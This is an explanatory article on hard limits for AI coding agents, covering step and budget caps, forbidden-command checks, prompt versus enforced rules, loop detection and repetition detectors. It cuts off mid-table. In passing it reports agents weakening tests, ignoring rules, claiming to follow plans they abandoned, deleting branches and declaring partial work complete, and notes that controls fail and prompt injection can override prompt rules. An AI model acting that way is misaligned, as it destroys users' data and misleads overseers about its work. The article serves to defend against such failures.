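# Hard Limits on AI Coding Agents: Step Limits, Forbidden-Command Lists, Retry Rules and Lock Files

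## How a coding agent works and where a limit can be attached

A coding agent is a language model that works on software by repeatedly choosing an action, receiving the result and choosing the next action. It reads and edits files, runs tests and issues shell commands (typed instructions for operating a computer), often for long stretches with nobody watching. Examples include Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI. Hard limits are fixed rules that ordinary software applies to the agent: a maximum number of steps, a list of forbidden commands, a cap on attempts at the same repair and a lock on certain files.

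The limits address two failures. An agent can loop, meaning it keeps acting without getting closer to finishing the task. It can also run a destructive command, one that deletes or overwrites something the user needed.

Public records include both data loss and infinite loops. In *What Breaks When LLMs Code?*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) started from 16,586 issues on GitHub, the code-hosting site, and confirmed 547 safety failures of coding tools in everyday use. Of these, 170 involved data loss; they classify infinite loops under resource exhaustion. An incident catalogue, *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026), attributes 67 of its 199 incidents to coding agents, more than to any other kind of system. Across all the kinds of agent it covers, data loss was the most common harm in real-world incidents (32 of 72). Neither collection gives a failure rate, because people report the runs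 that went wrong and nobody counts the rest. Loops are probably undercounted, because an agent that wastes an hour is less likely to prompt a bug report than one that deletes a database.

### One small task, turn by turn

The model only produces text. The harness, an ordinary program around the model, turns that text into action. Anthropic's documentation page *How Claude Code works* describes the harness as the layer that provides the tools and manages what the model sees. Another page, *How the agent loop works*, follows a run that begins with the request "Fix the failing tests in auth.ts".

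Before the model produces anything, the harness assembles the context, which is the text that the model receives at each turn. At this point it holds the harness's standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools, the project's instruction file (CLAUDE.md in Claude Code, AGENTS.md in many other products) and the user's request. The run then goes like this:

1. The model outputs a tool call, a structured request for one action. Here it requests the shell command `npm test`, which starts the project's tests. Nothing has happened on the computer yet. The harness runs the command and adds the output, three failures, to the context.
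2. The model receives everything from before plus the three failures, and requests the contents of `auth.ts` and of the test file `auth.test.ts`. The harness reads both files and adds their text.
3. The model requests an edit to `auth.ts` and then another `npm test`. The harness carries these out in order, and all three tests pass.
4. The model receives the passing result and answers in plain text, with no tool call. The harness takes the absence of a tool call as the end of the run.

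The basic loop ends when the model stops requesting actions. It doesn't check whether the task is finished or stop a model that keeps making requests. Anthropic's agent development kit doesn't limit turns or spending unless the developer sets a limit.

A tool call is plain data, so a program can inspect it. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, shows one from OpenAI's harness. It contains the tool's name (`shell`), the command (`cat README.md`, which displays a file), the folder to run it in, and an identifier. The harness then adds a second record with the same identifier and the command's output. Codex sends the whole history again at every pass, so each new prompt starts with an exact copy of the old one and the context keeps growing. When the context approaches the maximum the model can take in, the harness compacts it by replacing the older part with something shorter.

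A turn, or step, is one pass of this loop, in which the harness calls the model once and carries out whatever the model requests. Product documentation uses the term inconsistently. Bolin uses "turn" for everything between a user's message and the final answer, and notes that one turn could contain hundreds of tool calls. Anthropic's turn limit counts only the passes that include a tool call, so the run above uses three. Anyone copying a limit of 20 turns from one product to another should check what counts as a turn in each.

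### Four places for a limit

The first place to attach a limit is just before a tool call. In the third turn, the harness receives a request to edit `auth.ts` and can check it against a rule and refuse it before the file changes. If the model had instead asked to edit `auth.test.ts` to make the tests pass by weakening them, a rule protecting test files would block the edit at this point. Claude Code supports such checks through permission rules and hooks, which are users' own scripts that the harness runs at fixed points. A refusal does not end the run. The harness returns a rejection message in place of the result, and the model usually tries another approach or reports that it cannot proceed. A harness can also act earlier by leaving a tool out of the context, so that the model has no description of it.

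Checking at this point can prevent harm, but the harness can inspect only the request, and the text of a command does not show everything the command will do.

After a command runs, the harness can also check what it printed, whether it succeeded and which files changed. Rules about repetition need this information. If the second test run had shown the same three failures as the first, code in the harness could have recorded a failed repair, and after a second failed repair it could have stopped the run and asked the user a question. The drawback is that the action has already happened by then. Claude Code reduces this problem by taking a snapshot of each file before editing it, so the user can restore it. The snapshots cover only file changes. According to Anthropic's documentation, actions on databases, deployments and other remote systems have no such checkpoint.

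A limit can also apply to the whole loop, as a cap on turns, spending or time. It doesn't depend on what the agent is doing, which makes it hard to get wrong but also rather blunt. Anthropic gives the example of a two-turn limit on the run above. The harness would have stopped the agent after it ran the tests and read the files, just before it made the edit, leaving the bug in place. It would have stopped a hopeless run at the same point, because the limit depends only on the number of turns.

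The last place to attach a limit is outside the agent program, in the operating system or a remote service. An operating system can deny a program write access to a folder. A database can give the agent a login without permission to delete, and a code-hosting service can reject changes to a protected branch. These limits block an effect however the command is written, so Anthropic recommends a sandbox (an environment in which the operating system restricts the files and network a program can reach) for restrictions that must not depend on a command's wording. A sandbox may not cover every tool, though. Bolin notes that the Codex sandbox applies only to the shell tool that Codex provides, and that tools a user connects from other servers need their own guardrails.

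Harnesses combine several of these. Bui (2026), in *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal*, describes five safety layers in the open-source agent OpenDev:

- instructions in the prompt
- restrictions on which tools the model sees
- an approval system
- checks inside the tools, including a blocklist of dangerous patterns
- user-written hooks

Bui calls the five layers independent, meaning that if one fails, the other four still work. That seems a little overstated. Most of the layers act before the tool call, and the same program has to invoke all five, so a fault in that program could disable several at once.

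Looping and destructive commands call for different limits. Running the test suite once is fine, but running it eighty times with no edit in between is a loop, and a check that looks at one call at a time will pass all eighty. Detecting a loop requires a record of earlier steps, so the useful places for a limit are after the result and around the agent's main loop. A destructive command is a single action that may come in the first turn, well inside any step limit, so only a check before the call or a restriction outside the program can prevent it.

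The two failures sometimes overlap. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (2026) examines feedback paths that can repeatedly trigger costly or state-changing actions with no effective bound. The catalogue of 199 incidents includes two in which an agent's attempt to recover from an error escalated into the harm. A retry limit might prevent some of this damage, but only what would happen after the agent reaches the limit.

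### Prompt rules and enforced rules

All four places are outside the model. The easier alternative is to write the limit into the model's instructions, for instance as a line in CLAUDE.md that forbids deleting branches. This is a prompt rule, which the model may fail to follow. An enforced rule is one that the harness or the operating system applies whatever the model decides. According to Anthropic's page on permissions, Claude Code enforces the permission rules, not the model. Instructions in a prompt or in CLAUDE.md shape what the model attempts, but "they don't change what Claude Code allows".

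Anthropic's *Steering Claude Code* (2026) says a model will follow a rule in its context most of the time, but can fail to do so in a long session, in an ambiguous situation, or under prompt injection, when a file the agent reads contains text disguised as an instruction. Compaction can also remove details from early in the conversation, so a prohibition the user typed in the first message may no longer be in the context halfway through a long run. Claude Code rereads the project's main CLAUDE.md after compaction, so a prompt rule is safer in that file.

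Columbia University's DAPLab described the resulting behaviour in January 2026, from experience with the coding agent Cline running Claude Sonnet 4.5. The agent would announce a plan, build half of it and claim to have followed it. It also ignored coding conventions that were set out in explicit rules. DAPLab argued that rule files "just add text". This is one user's account of an older model, and it doesn't count how often the failures occurred. The proposed remedies are to have the agent tick off each step of a written plan, or to put the relevant policies at the top of the prompt. Both still leave compliance to the model, unless a program checks the ticks.

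Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues (2026), in *Do They Do as They Are Told?*, wrote scripts to check whether agents' code changes followed 2,053 instructions from real projects' context files. Average compliance was 59.8%. Agents followed 54.4% of the instructions every time and never followed 37.3%. The median instruction applied to only three changes, so the evidence for any single instruction is limited, and in a manually checked sample only 71% of the scripts implemented their instruction correctly. About half of the instructions concerned details of how to write the code, so the average is not an estimate of how often agents obey a ban on deleting things.

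*A First Look at Coding Agents' Compliance with AI Contribution Rules* (2026) comes closer to testing prohibitions. It tested four agents on the rules that open-source projects set for AI contributions. Compliance was mixed for rules that add a step, such as disclosing the use of AI, but no agent complied with rules that required it to refuse the work or hand it off. Part of the reason is that the agents opened the relevant policy file in only 12 of 347 unaided runs. But even when the ban was quoted word for word, three of the four agents never refused, and Codex with GPT-5.5 refused only 10% of the time. Prompt rules are probably least effective when they conflict with the task itself, as many safety limits do.

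Sharma (2026) makes the most direct comparison in *ContextCov*, giving an agent running GPT-5.2 the same project rules in two forms on 300 bug-fixing tasks. With the rules as text only, 67.0% of the final changes were free of violations. When a program also checked the rules and returned each violation to the agent, the figure rose to 88.3%, and the agent fixed slightly more bugs (57.3% against 53.0%). The comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of enforcement, because the same checks supplied the feedback and graded the results, and human annotators upheld only 83% of a sample of the violations that the checks flagged in existing code. The remaining violations all concerned code style. None concerned forbidden commands, because the program intercepted those before they ran. The reason to enforce a rule is that interception makes this result nearly certain.

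Prompt rules can still be useful. Some rules are hard to check mechanically, such as a principle about how two components should interact, and for those Sharma's system instead uses a second model that issues warnings. Current agents also seldom test a boundary. Dhuri (2026), in *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, tested several agents against an enforced gate. They rarely tried to cross it, with or without a rules file, and the gate blocked every attempt. The study was too small to determine whether the file made any difference.

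Enforced rules can also fail, either because the code is faulty or because the user misjudges what they cover. Yan (2026), in *Losing and Reclaiming Control*, reconstructed 30 public incidents in which an agent or its controls departed from what the user expected. In three, a control failed even though the user had understood it correctly. One developer had written rules for Gemini CLI against dangerous commands, and the tool listed 14 of them as active, but it did not apply them to shell commands and the agent deleted a branch twice. In 17 other incidents, the control existed, but the user could not see what it covered or which part of the agent enforced it. Yan chose the cases for their detail, so the counts don't measure how often such failures occur. The cases suggest triggering a new limit once, on something harmless, before relying on it.

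## Step limits, budgets and timeouts

The simplest hard limit is a counter around the agent's main loop. A step limit counts turns, a budget counts dollars or tokens (the fragments of text by which model providers measure and charge for use), and a timeout counts minutes. When the count reaches its maximum, the harness ends the run. All of this fits in a few lines:

```
turns = 0, spent = 0
repeat:
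    if turns >= max_turns or spent >= max_budget or time_used >= max_time:
        end the run and report which limit it reached
    reply = call the model with the context
    turns = turns + 1
    spent = spent + cost of the reply
    if the reply contains no tool calls:
        end the run and return the reply
    results = carry out the tool calls
    add the reply and the results to the context
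```

A run under a turn limit must end, whatever the model outputs, as long as every model call and tool call eventually returns. A command that never returns stops the loop from reaching the next limit check, so harnesses also need a timeout on each command. *Do Coding Agents Reuse Existing Code or Reinvent the Wheel?* (2026) used two setups, one of which limited each command to 120 seconds and the agent's total work on a request to 2,400 seconds.

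Because the check comes between turns, a run can exceed its limit by one turn. Claude Code can price a response only after it arrives, so Anthropic advises leaving some headroom under a dollar cap. A stricter harness estimates the next call's usage before making it. In *Does Your Agent Need to Know Its Budget?*, Nabi, Alam and colleagues (2026) built one that added the expected size of the next prompt and 512 tokens for the reply to the running total, and ended the run if the sum exceeded the cap. With this design, some runs end with part of their budget unspent.

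### What to count

A turn count is the easiest limit to reproduce because it doesn't depend on prices or machine speed. The final answer also uses a turn, so for the failing-tests run, which has three turns of tool calls, Anthropic would advise a limit of four. With a limit of three, the agent fixes the bug and the tests pass, but the run ends in an error with no closing message. The drawback is that turns vary enormously in size. One turn may read a short file, while another may include a dozen tool calls and a context twenty times as long.

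Tokens measure the model's workload more closely. Docker's *Budget* documents a budget feature in a tool that runs agents from a configuration file. The feature adds up input and output tokens over the whole session, and the total keeps rising after compaction has shortened the context. A token cap still doesn't account for price differences between models.

A dollar cap limits what most users worry about, but it depends on accurate prices. Claude Code estimates spending itself, and Anthropic warns that the estimate can differ from the bill. In Docker's tool, a model with no listed price adds nothing to the total, so a dollar cap alone would never stop an agent running on one, though the tool does display a warning.

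Elapsed time is the only one of the four that includes waiting. It also depends on things unrelated to the task, such as how busy the server is, and a slower machine completes fewer turns in the same ten minutes. Docker counts only the time agents spend working, because an ordinary clock would also count the time the user spends reading the output or taking a break.

Helper agents complicate all of these counts. If each helper had its own allowance, an agent could multiply its budget by starting more helpers. Docker's tool and Claude Code's dollar cap both avoid this by counting helpers' usage toward a shared total. Counts can also reset at different times. In a running Claude Code session, the turn count can restart when a developer sends a new message, while the dollar total carries on. If the user later resumes the session from the command line, the dollars spent in earlier runs no longer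 count.

Defaults vary a lot. The table adds two frameworks on which developers build their own agents, the OpenAI Agents SDK and LangGraph.

| Product | What the limit counts | Default | At the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | turns or estimated dollars | no limit | ends with an error result |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | turns | 10 | raises an error |
| LangGraph | supersteps | 25 | raises an error |
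| Docker's agent tool | dollars, tokens or working time | no limit | ends with a message naming the limit |

Claude Code's two limits work only in print mode, the non-interactive mode for scripts. OpenAI's *Running agents* explains the turn limit but doesn't give its default, which the package registry Tessl lists as 10. LangChain's *RECURSION_LIMIT_FLOOR* gives LangGraph's default limit as 25 supersteps, where a superstep is one round of the framework's scheduling. In a simple agent, the model call and the tools' work take separate supersteps, so 25 supersteps cover about twelve turns.

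These numbers are low for coding. In *More with Less* (Gao and Peng, 2026), agents worked on real GitHub issues without a turn limit, and the median run took 28 to 52 turns, depending on the model. A default of 10 would have cut off most of those runs. That default is probably sensible for an assistant that looks up an order and answers a question. Developers building a coding agent on one of these frameworks should raise the limit, and those running Claude Code unattended should set one.

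### The cost of a run

Long runs cost more than their turn count suggests, because the harness sends the whole history to the model again at every turn. Suppose the context starts with *b* tokens and each turn adds *d*. The first turn reads *b* tokens, the second reads *b* + *d*, and turn *k* reads *b* + (*k* − 1)*d*. Adding up *n* turns gives

total input tokens = *nb* + *dn*(*n* − 1)/2

The second term grows with the square of the number of turns. With *b* = 10,000 and *d* = 2,000, a run of 50 turns uses 2.95 million input tokens and a run of 100 turns uses 10.9 million, or 3.7 times as many. At $3 per million input tokens, the price of Claude 4 Sonnet in Gao and Peng's study, the two runs would cost about $9 and $33, excluding output.

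Real values of *d* may be smaller. In Gao and Peng's unrestricted runs, Claude averaged 57 turns and 1.86 million input tokens per task, which fits a *d* of about 800 if *b* is 10,000. Input tokens still made up 95% of the cost.

Prompt caching lowers the price of this rereading. The provider stores a processed version of the start of the prompt and charges less for that part when the next prompt begins with exactly the same text. In an agent's loop, each prompt repeats the previous one and adds only the *d* tokens from the latest turn. Over the whole run, the provider therefore charges full price for *b* + (*n* − 1)*d* tokens and the reduced price for the rest. If a cached token costs a tenth of an ordinary one, the 50-turn run costs the same as 0.39 million ordinary tokens and the 100-turn run the same as 1.28 million.

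That cuts the bill by almost 90%, but doubling the length still more than triples the bill. The calculation leaves out any charge for storing the text and assumes the stored copy never expires. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found that input tokens dominated the cost of coding agents even with caching.

Compaction caps how much context the model processes each turn, so the total cost grows roughly in a straight line with further turns. But compaction also rewrites the history, and the provider has to process the rewritten part again at full price.

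### Gao and Peng's test of turn limits

Gao and Peng tested how turn limits affect an agent's cost and the share of tasks it solves. They took 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real GitHub issues where the project's own tests decide whether a fix works. They ran the open-source TRAE Agent with three models, first with no limit and then with limits at the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles of each model's own turn counts. For Claude 4 Sonnet, these limits were 44, 52 and 64 turns. After each turn, the harness added a reminder of how many turns remained. The table gives the share of tasks solved and the total cost.

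| Turn limit | Claude 4 Sonnet | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 75%, $585 | 63%, $408 | 62%, $322 |
| 75th percentile | 71%, $447 | 65%, $129 | 57%, $198 |
| 50th percentile | 63%, $384 | 52%, $82 | 57%, $163 |
| 25th percentile | 60%, $313 | 26%, $51 | 49%, $120 |

Gao and Peng recommend a limit at the 75th percentile, where costs fell by 24% to 68% and solve rates changed little. The savings are large enough to be credible, and they fit the cost formula, because a limit removes late turns, which cost the most. At this limit, Gemini took 1,117 fewer turns in total and read 156 million fewer input tokens, or about 139,000 for each turn removed. Its unrestricted runs averaged 61,000 per turn. However, Gao and Peng switched prompt caching off, so users who have it on will probably save less money.

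The solve rates support much weaker conclusions, because each model attempted each task only once per setting. If the runs were independent, the difference between two solve rates from 100 tasks would have a margin of error of about 12 or 13 percentage points. Using the same tasks in both settings narrows that margin somewhat, but the changes at the 75th-percentile limit (a loss of four tasks, a gain of two, a loss of five) could easily be noise. Gemini's drop at the 25th-percentile limit, from 63 solved tasks to 26, is clearly too large to be noise. In 63 of its 100 runs at that limit, the agent produced no patch.

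Gao and Peng suggest that Gemini's small gain came from a "moderate sense of urgency", and illustrate it with a bug that the limited agent fixed in 35 turns while the unlimited one went astray for 82. When they repeated both versions ten times, the limited agent solved the task eight times and the unlimited one four times, a suggestive but not statistically significant difference. A second pair of example runs came out at four successes against two, so the evidence for the urgency explanation remains weak.

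#### Do reminders help?

Gao and Peng also report that limits lower solve rates far more without reminders. At the 25th percentile, Claude solved 60% of tasks with reminders and 24% without. At the 75th, it solved 71% and 63%. They calculated the figures without reminders from the unrestricted runs, rather than by running an agent under a silent limit. Any solved task that had taken more turns than the limit was counted as a failure with an empty patch. This assumes that a stopped agent leaves no usable edits, but some harnesses submit whatever edits exist when the agent is stopped, and some of those would pass the tests. The 24% is therefore better read as a lower bound.

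Nabi and colleagues did test a silent limit, using token caps on much shorter repairs. On the larger of their two task sets, a Qwen model with 30 billion parameters made four attempts at each of 136 faulty functions. It solved 73.5% with no cap and 53.5% under a silent cap of 1,532 tokens, enough for about two attempts. Telling the model its budget raised the capped result to 57.9%, but a sentence of similar length that said only that the task was one of a batch of automated evaluations raised it to 60.7%. A running countdown did no better than an unrelated line in the same place.

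A difference between the two harnesses could explain why this result appears to contradict Gao and Peng's. In Nabi and colleagues' setup, every turn produces a complete program that the harness tests immediately, so the agent always has something to show. TRAE Agent has to decide when it has finished, and can spend its whole allowance reading files. In *Do Coding Agents Reuse Existing Code or Reinvent the Wheel?*, a similar agent received a count of commands used with each result, because without it agents tended to explore until the budget ran out and submit nothing. Reminders probably help when the agent must stop exploring in time to submit its work. Running Gao and Peng's tasks under a silent limit would settle whether this explanation is right.

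#### One-time extensions

In the last part of the study, each agent started with a lower limit and received one extension if it ran out. Claude, for example, started with 52 turns and could get 12 more. Solve rates stayed within two points of those under a fixed limit at the 75th percentile, and costs fell by 12% to 24%. Starting at the 25th percentile and extending to the 50th saved 6% to 24% over a fixed limit at the 50th.

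The saving must come either from the lower number in the reminders, which apparently led agents to finish sooner, or from chance. Gao and Peng attribute it to a high fixed limit wasting turns on easy tasks. That can't be quite right, because unused turns cost nothing and both versions allow the same maximum, so agents that behaved the same way under both would have cost the same. An extension granted silently would save nothing over the higher limit, though it would give a supervisor a natural moment to look at the run.

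### Longer tasks and newer models

All three of Gao and Peng's models date from 2025, and their turn counts don't carry over to current models. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) shows how far off a borrowed number can be. It tested the model Kimi K3 on five tasks from the same benchmark, first with a limit of 60 turns, which stopped 112 runs. When those runs were repeated with a limit of 120 turns, 108 completed successfully. The original limit also stopped more of the runs that started from sparse instructions, because those take more turns.

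Other 2026 results differ widely on what extra budget buys:

- On long web-browsing tasks, doubling the limit from 100 to 200 steps raised Claude Opus 4.6 from 44.5% to 76.5% of tasks completed perfectly, according to *Odysseys* (2026).
- On desktop software, Kimi K2.6 went from 17.0% at 25 steps to 34.3% at 100, then reached only 35.7% at 181, as *DeskCraft* (2026) reports. It completed nothing further after 200.
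- On hacking challenges, doubling one model's allowance from 2.5 to 5 million tokens made almost no difference in *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), even though that model ran out of tokens on about 81% of the tasks it failed.
- Agents that wrote Java tests produced passing tests 10.5% of the time with 60 seconds and 92.4% with 600, in *Executable but Unfaithful* (2026). The extra time did much less for whether the stand-in components in those tests behaved like the real ones.

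The number of runs that hit a limit is weak evidence of whether the limit is too low, because some of those runs are a few turns from success and others would fail with any budget. The Kimi K3 study suggests an easy check: rerunning a sample of the stopped runs with twice the limit. If most of them then succeed, the limit is too low.

Failed runs tend to be longer than successful ones. In *EngiWorld* (2026), a test of agents on professional engineering software, failed runs used 1.7 to 4.0 times as many turns as successful runs in all but one type of task. Bai and colleagues ran eight models four times on each of the 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks and compared each model's runs on the same task by cost. Accuracy rose a little from the cheapest run to the second cheapest, then levelled off. In the expensive runs, agents kept reopening and re-editing the same files. A step limit caps this kind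 of waste, although some loops do damage well before reaching it.

A limit based on past runs of similar tasks is likely to work better than one the agent proposes. When Bai and colleagues asked models to predict their token use before starting, the predictions correlated only weakly to moderately with actual use (0.39 at best), and all the models guessed too low.

Tight dollar caps can look worse than they are. *TestEvo-Bench* (2026) reports that Claude Code with Opus 4.7 succeeded on 70.6% of test-writing tasks with $3 per task but only 44.2% with $1. The second figure is a recalculation, like the results for Gao and Peng's silent limits. The benchmark counted every run that had cost more than $1 as a failure, so no agent worked under the lower cap.

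#### When the agent stops first

On tasks lasting hours, many runs end before the time limit. *Long-Horizon Scaling* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) analysed 665 runs on research-engineering tasks with budgets of 2 to 12 hours, and a public set of runs on software tasks with a 20-hour cap. Agents ended 66% of the research runs themselves, typically after about a third of the allotted time, and 77% of the software runs ended before the deadline. The agents tended to stop just after submitting a version, whether or not it had improved the score. Comparable runs that continued gained another 4.8 points out of 100 on the research tasks and 7.2 on the software tasks.

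For these tasks the harness may need the opposite kind of rule, one that keeps the work going after the agent stops. Zheng and colleagues replayed the recorded runs to estimate the effect of starting a new run each time an agent quit early. Restarting added 4.4 and 3.5 points without raising the time limit, though it used working time that the agents had left unused. Restarting after a stretch without improvement did no better than simpler rules at equal working time. A run that had gone a long time without improvement was less likely to improve soon, but when it did, the gain was just as large.

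Removing the limit doesn't solve the problem either. In *Agent in a Bottle* (2026), many runs exhausted a budget of 5 million tokens. When the researchers let agents continue past it, some improved substantially, but most of them still fell short for reasons unrelated to the budget. One agent submitted a partial file of 49 answers and declared the task complete with nearly 4.95 million tokens left.

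A timeout can also trigger a change of model. Zhou, Sviridov and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Inference Cost of Coding Agents with Timeout Cascades*, simulated a policy that gives each task to a small model first and passes it to one about twelve times larger if the small one fails or runs out of time. On 466 SWE-bench Verified tasks, this used 16.4% less GPU time than the large model alone, with no loss in solve rate. The timeout works because when the small model can solve a task, it usually does so quickly. Hard tasks take longer under this policy, so it suits unattended work.

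### What a stopped run leaves behind

When the harness reaches a limit, it stops calling the model but doesn't undo any changes. Suppose an agent is renaming a function that appears in ten files, and the run ends after the sixth. Six files now use the new name and four still use the old one, so the code is in worse shape than before the run, and the program may no longer start. The agent also leaves no final message about how far it got.

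Harnesses return different things when an agent reaches a limit. Claude Code returns an error result with the cost so far and a session identifier, which the user can use to resume the session with its full history, including the files the agent read and the actions it took. The OpenAI kit raises an error by default, though a developer can supply a handler that returns a fixed message instead. OpenAI's guide classes a turn limit as a failure to handle, unlike a pause for human approval, which is meant to resume from saved state. One developer complained in a forum post, *MaxTurnsExceeded error during agent tool execution*, that after the error they couldn't retrieve the agent's output or the last tool result, even though some of the work seemed complete.

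LangGraph users have run into the same problem. In *What does recursionLimit actually count in createAgent?*, the forum user nirgi wanted to stop an agent just before the limit because the error seemed to discard the partial answer. LangChain's *How to return state before hitting recursion limit* suggests tracking the remaining steps inside the run and returning the current state while there is still a step left. In any harness, a soft limit a few turns before the hard one gives the agent a chance to put the code back into a working state and write down what work remains.

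The harness can also submit whatever work the agent has done so far. Nabi and colleagues describe SWE-agent, a widely used research agent, doing this when a run exceeds its dollar budget. This is reasonable in a benchmark, where tests will check the result. In a real project, somebody must then review an unfinished change that may look finished.

Commits limit how much work is lost when a run is cut off. A commit is a snapshot of a project's files in the version-control system Git. If the agent commits each time the tests pass, a run that ends halfway through the next change loses only that change, and the user can return to the last working version. The agents in the first of Zheng and colleagues' sets committed as they worked, so the researchers could grade nearly every commit afterwards. Keeping the best graded version instead of the last one raised scores by about 8 points out of 100.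 Few ordinary projects have such a grader, but a test suite can at least identify the last commit that passed.

A separate working copy protects the user's own files. Git can check out a second copy of a project, called a worktree, in another folder and on its own branch. Claude Code has a startup option, listed by Mintlify, that runs the agent in a worktree. If the run goes badly, the user can delete the folder, and the main copy is unchanged. Giving each parallel attempt its own worktree also keeps them from overwriting one another's edits.

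Starting the next attempt from a clean copy of the project is often simpler than repairing a half-finished attempt. In Zhou and colleagues' simulation, the larger model starts from the original project and receives none of the small model's edits or reasoning. This throws away some useful work, but the larger model doesn't have to work out which earlier edits were mistakes.

Commits and worktrees, like Claude Code's own file snapshots, can't reverse changes to a database or another remote system. The agent's commands can also reach folders outside its worktree unless the operating system prevents it, so a worktree isn't a sandbox.

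### Why a step limit does not limit the damage of one step

A run of *n* turns can do at most *n* times the worst damage of a single turn. A step limit caps *n* but doesn't reduce the damage a single turn can do, so an agent limited to one turn can still delete data.

Budgets also don't limit how much harm a single command can do. A command that erases a database takes perhaps twenty tokens to write, so the action that uses the fewest tokens in a run may do the most harm. A single command can also start a script that changes thousands of files, or a background process that keeps running after the harness has ended the loop. Timeouts can interrupt a long command, but a command killed partway through rearranging a database may leave the database in a worse state than if the command had finished or never started.

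Shorter runs give an agent fewer chances to cause an accident. If each turn carried an independent one-in-10,000 chance of a destructive command, a run of 50 turns would have a 0.5% chance of at least one, and a run of 100 turns about 1%. Halving the limit would roughly halve the risk for runs that would otherwise use all their turns. In practice the chance probably varies from turn to turn, and a lower limit does not make losing a production database any less serious when it happens.

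## Loops that a step limit misses, and repetition detectors

A turn limit ends only the loop whose turns it counts. Suppose a script runs a coding agent with a limit of 50 turns, runs the project's tests when the agent stops, and starts the agent again if any test fails. Every run ends by turn 50, but the script can keep starting new runs all night because the limit covers only the inner loop of model and tool calls, not the outer loop of runs and tests.

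### Nested limits

When each level has its own limit, the limits multiply. Take a script that makes up to 3 attempts at a task and starts 4 sub-agents (helper agents that each work in their own context) in every attempt. Each sub-agent may take 50 turns, and the code that contacts the model provider repeats a failed call, up to 3 tries in all. Together these settings permit

3 attempts × 4 sub-agents × 50 turns × 3 tries = 1,800 model calls

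although no single setting is higher than 50. A real run would rarely come close, because reaching 1,800 requires every model call to fail twice and then succeed. Without failed calls the maximum is 600. The multiplication matters more when somebody changes a setting: raising the attempts from 3 to 5 looks minor, but it permits another 1,200 calls. If any of the four limits is missing, there is no maximum at all.

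The remedy is to count every level towards a single total. Docker's tool and Claude Code's dollar cap do this for helper agents within one session. But a script that starts a new session for each attempt also starts a new total, so the script needs its own counter. OpenDev gives each helper a separate turn budget, which Bui describes as preventing unbounded execution. This limits each helper, but the total still depends on how many helpers are started by the main agent, which can start several at once.

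Agents that message one another also need a limit on the whole conversation, because each agent can stay within its own step limit on every message while the exchange continues. Claude's desktop app limits how many messages a coding session can send to the user's other sessions before it waits for the user to type again. Anthropic (2026) raised that limit from 10 to 20 in November.

### IAL-Scan: searching code for missing bounds

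In *When Agents Do Not Stop*, Hou, Wang and colleagues present IAL-Scan, a tool that searches a project's source code for infinite agentic loops without running the project. It works in four steps:

1. It reads the Python files and lists everything relevant to looping: loops, model calls, tool calls, places where the context grows, limits and exits. The list includes loops that a framework creates behind the scenes, such as a LangGraph connection that sends tool results back to the model.
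2. It joins these parts into a graph, with an arrow wherever one part can lead to another.
3. It finds the cycles, meaning paths that lead back to where they started. It keeps those that an agent can reach and that involve agent actions, costly calls or growing context, and it drops ordinary loops such as paging through search results.
4. For each remaining cycle, it works out what decides whether to go round again, and whether any limit covers that decision.

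The last step matters most because a limit near the loop is not enough. A turn limit on an agent inside the cycle doesn't count, and neither does an exit that depends on the model's output. In one project, bisheng, the code keeps calling the model as long as its reply contains a web search request. The model will probably stop requesting searches at some point, but nothing forces it to. The code also has a `break` statement, but it exits only a smaller loop inside the main one.

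The researchers ran IAL-Scan on 6,549 repositories of agent software. It found 340 candidate cycles in 264 projects, and a language model (GPT-5.5) discarded most of these, leaving 74 reports. Two of the researchers checked each report and confirmed 68 failures in 47 projects. The other six cases had a working limit that was hard to find in the code, such as a framework's default of three iterations.

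Of the 68 confirmed failures, 17 were retries with no maximum, 16 were repeated tool calls and 14 were chats between agents with no turn limit. The remaining 21 included workflows that loop back on themselves and agents that are triggered again by their own messages. A typical retry failure is in LiteRAG, where a planner calls the model until it returns a plan that the program can parse and accept. The code discards parsing errors and sends rejected plans back to the same model call, so the loop continues for as long as the model produces bad plans. An assistant published by NVIDIA responds to an empty reply by adding a request for "a real output" to the context and trying again, so each pass uses slightly more tokens than the last.

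The confirmed count, 47 of 6,549 projects (0.7%), is not a reliable estimate of how many agent projects have this problem. A confirmed failure is a path in the code with no limit, and it may never have run without stopping in practice. IAL-Scan also misses some failures. The researchers found seven by reviewing the reports of two comparison methods, but they ran those methods only on the 264 projects where IAL-Scan already had a candidate, so nobody searched the other 6,285 for missed loops. The model's filtering also varies. In three runs over the same candidates, the final reports included 68, 64 and 60 of the confirmed failures.

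The projects are Python applications of many kinds, built on eight frameworks, and not all of them are coding agents. The search would have missed OpenDev, whose code is in Rust. The results do show that developers leave out bounds even when their framework offers a setting for one.

Asking a coding agent to look for such loops is a plausible alternative to a specialized tool. Codex, with three minutes per project, found 50 of the 68 failures, but it also raised many false alarms and timed out or hit an error in 75 projects. The comparison favors IAL-Scan, which found all 68 by construction.

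### A repetition detector, step by step

Even a well-placed step limit lets a stuck agent use up its remaining turns. If the limit is 120 turns and the agent starts repeating itself at turn 10, it wastes 110 turns. A repetition detector is code that compares recent tool calls and intervenes when they repeat, so it can act much sooner.

A rule that checks only for errors would miss loops in which the repeated calls succeed. In *Gemini 2.5 Pro*, a post on Google's developer forum, a developer described a model that kept calling a tool after the call had succeeded, in some cases for 37 hours. The same prompt finished within seconds when the developer ran it again a few minutes later. In version 2.1.187 of Claude Code, Anthropic fixed a similar fault that could make the model keep calling the tool that delivers its structured answer after the answer had already gone through.

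Bui added a detector to OpenDev after seeing agents repeat identical calls, for example reading a file that didn't exist. It turns each tool call into a fingerprint by hashing the tool's name and arguments, which means computing a short code that is the same whenever the input is the same. It then works roughly like this:

```
recent = fingerprints of the last 20 tool calls
for each tool call the model requests:
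    f = hash(tool name, arguments)
    add f to recent
    if f appears 3 or more times in recent:
        if the agent has already had a warning about f:
            pause and ask the user: Allow or Break?
        else:
            skip this turn's tool calls
            add a warning to the context
```

Here is the detector on a run of six calls, one per turn:

| Call | Request | Times in the last 20 | What the harness does |
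|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | read `config.json` | 1 | runs it; file not found |
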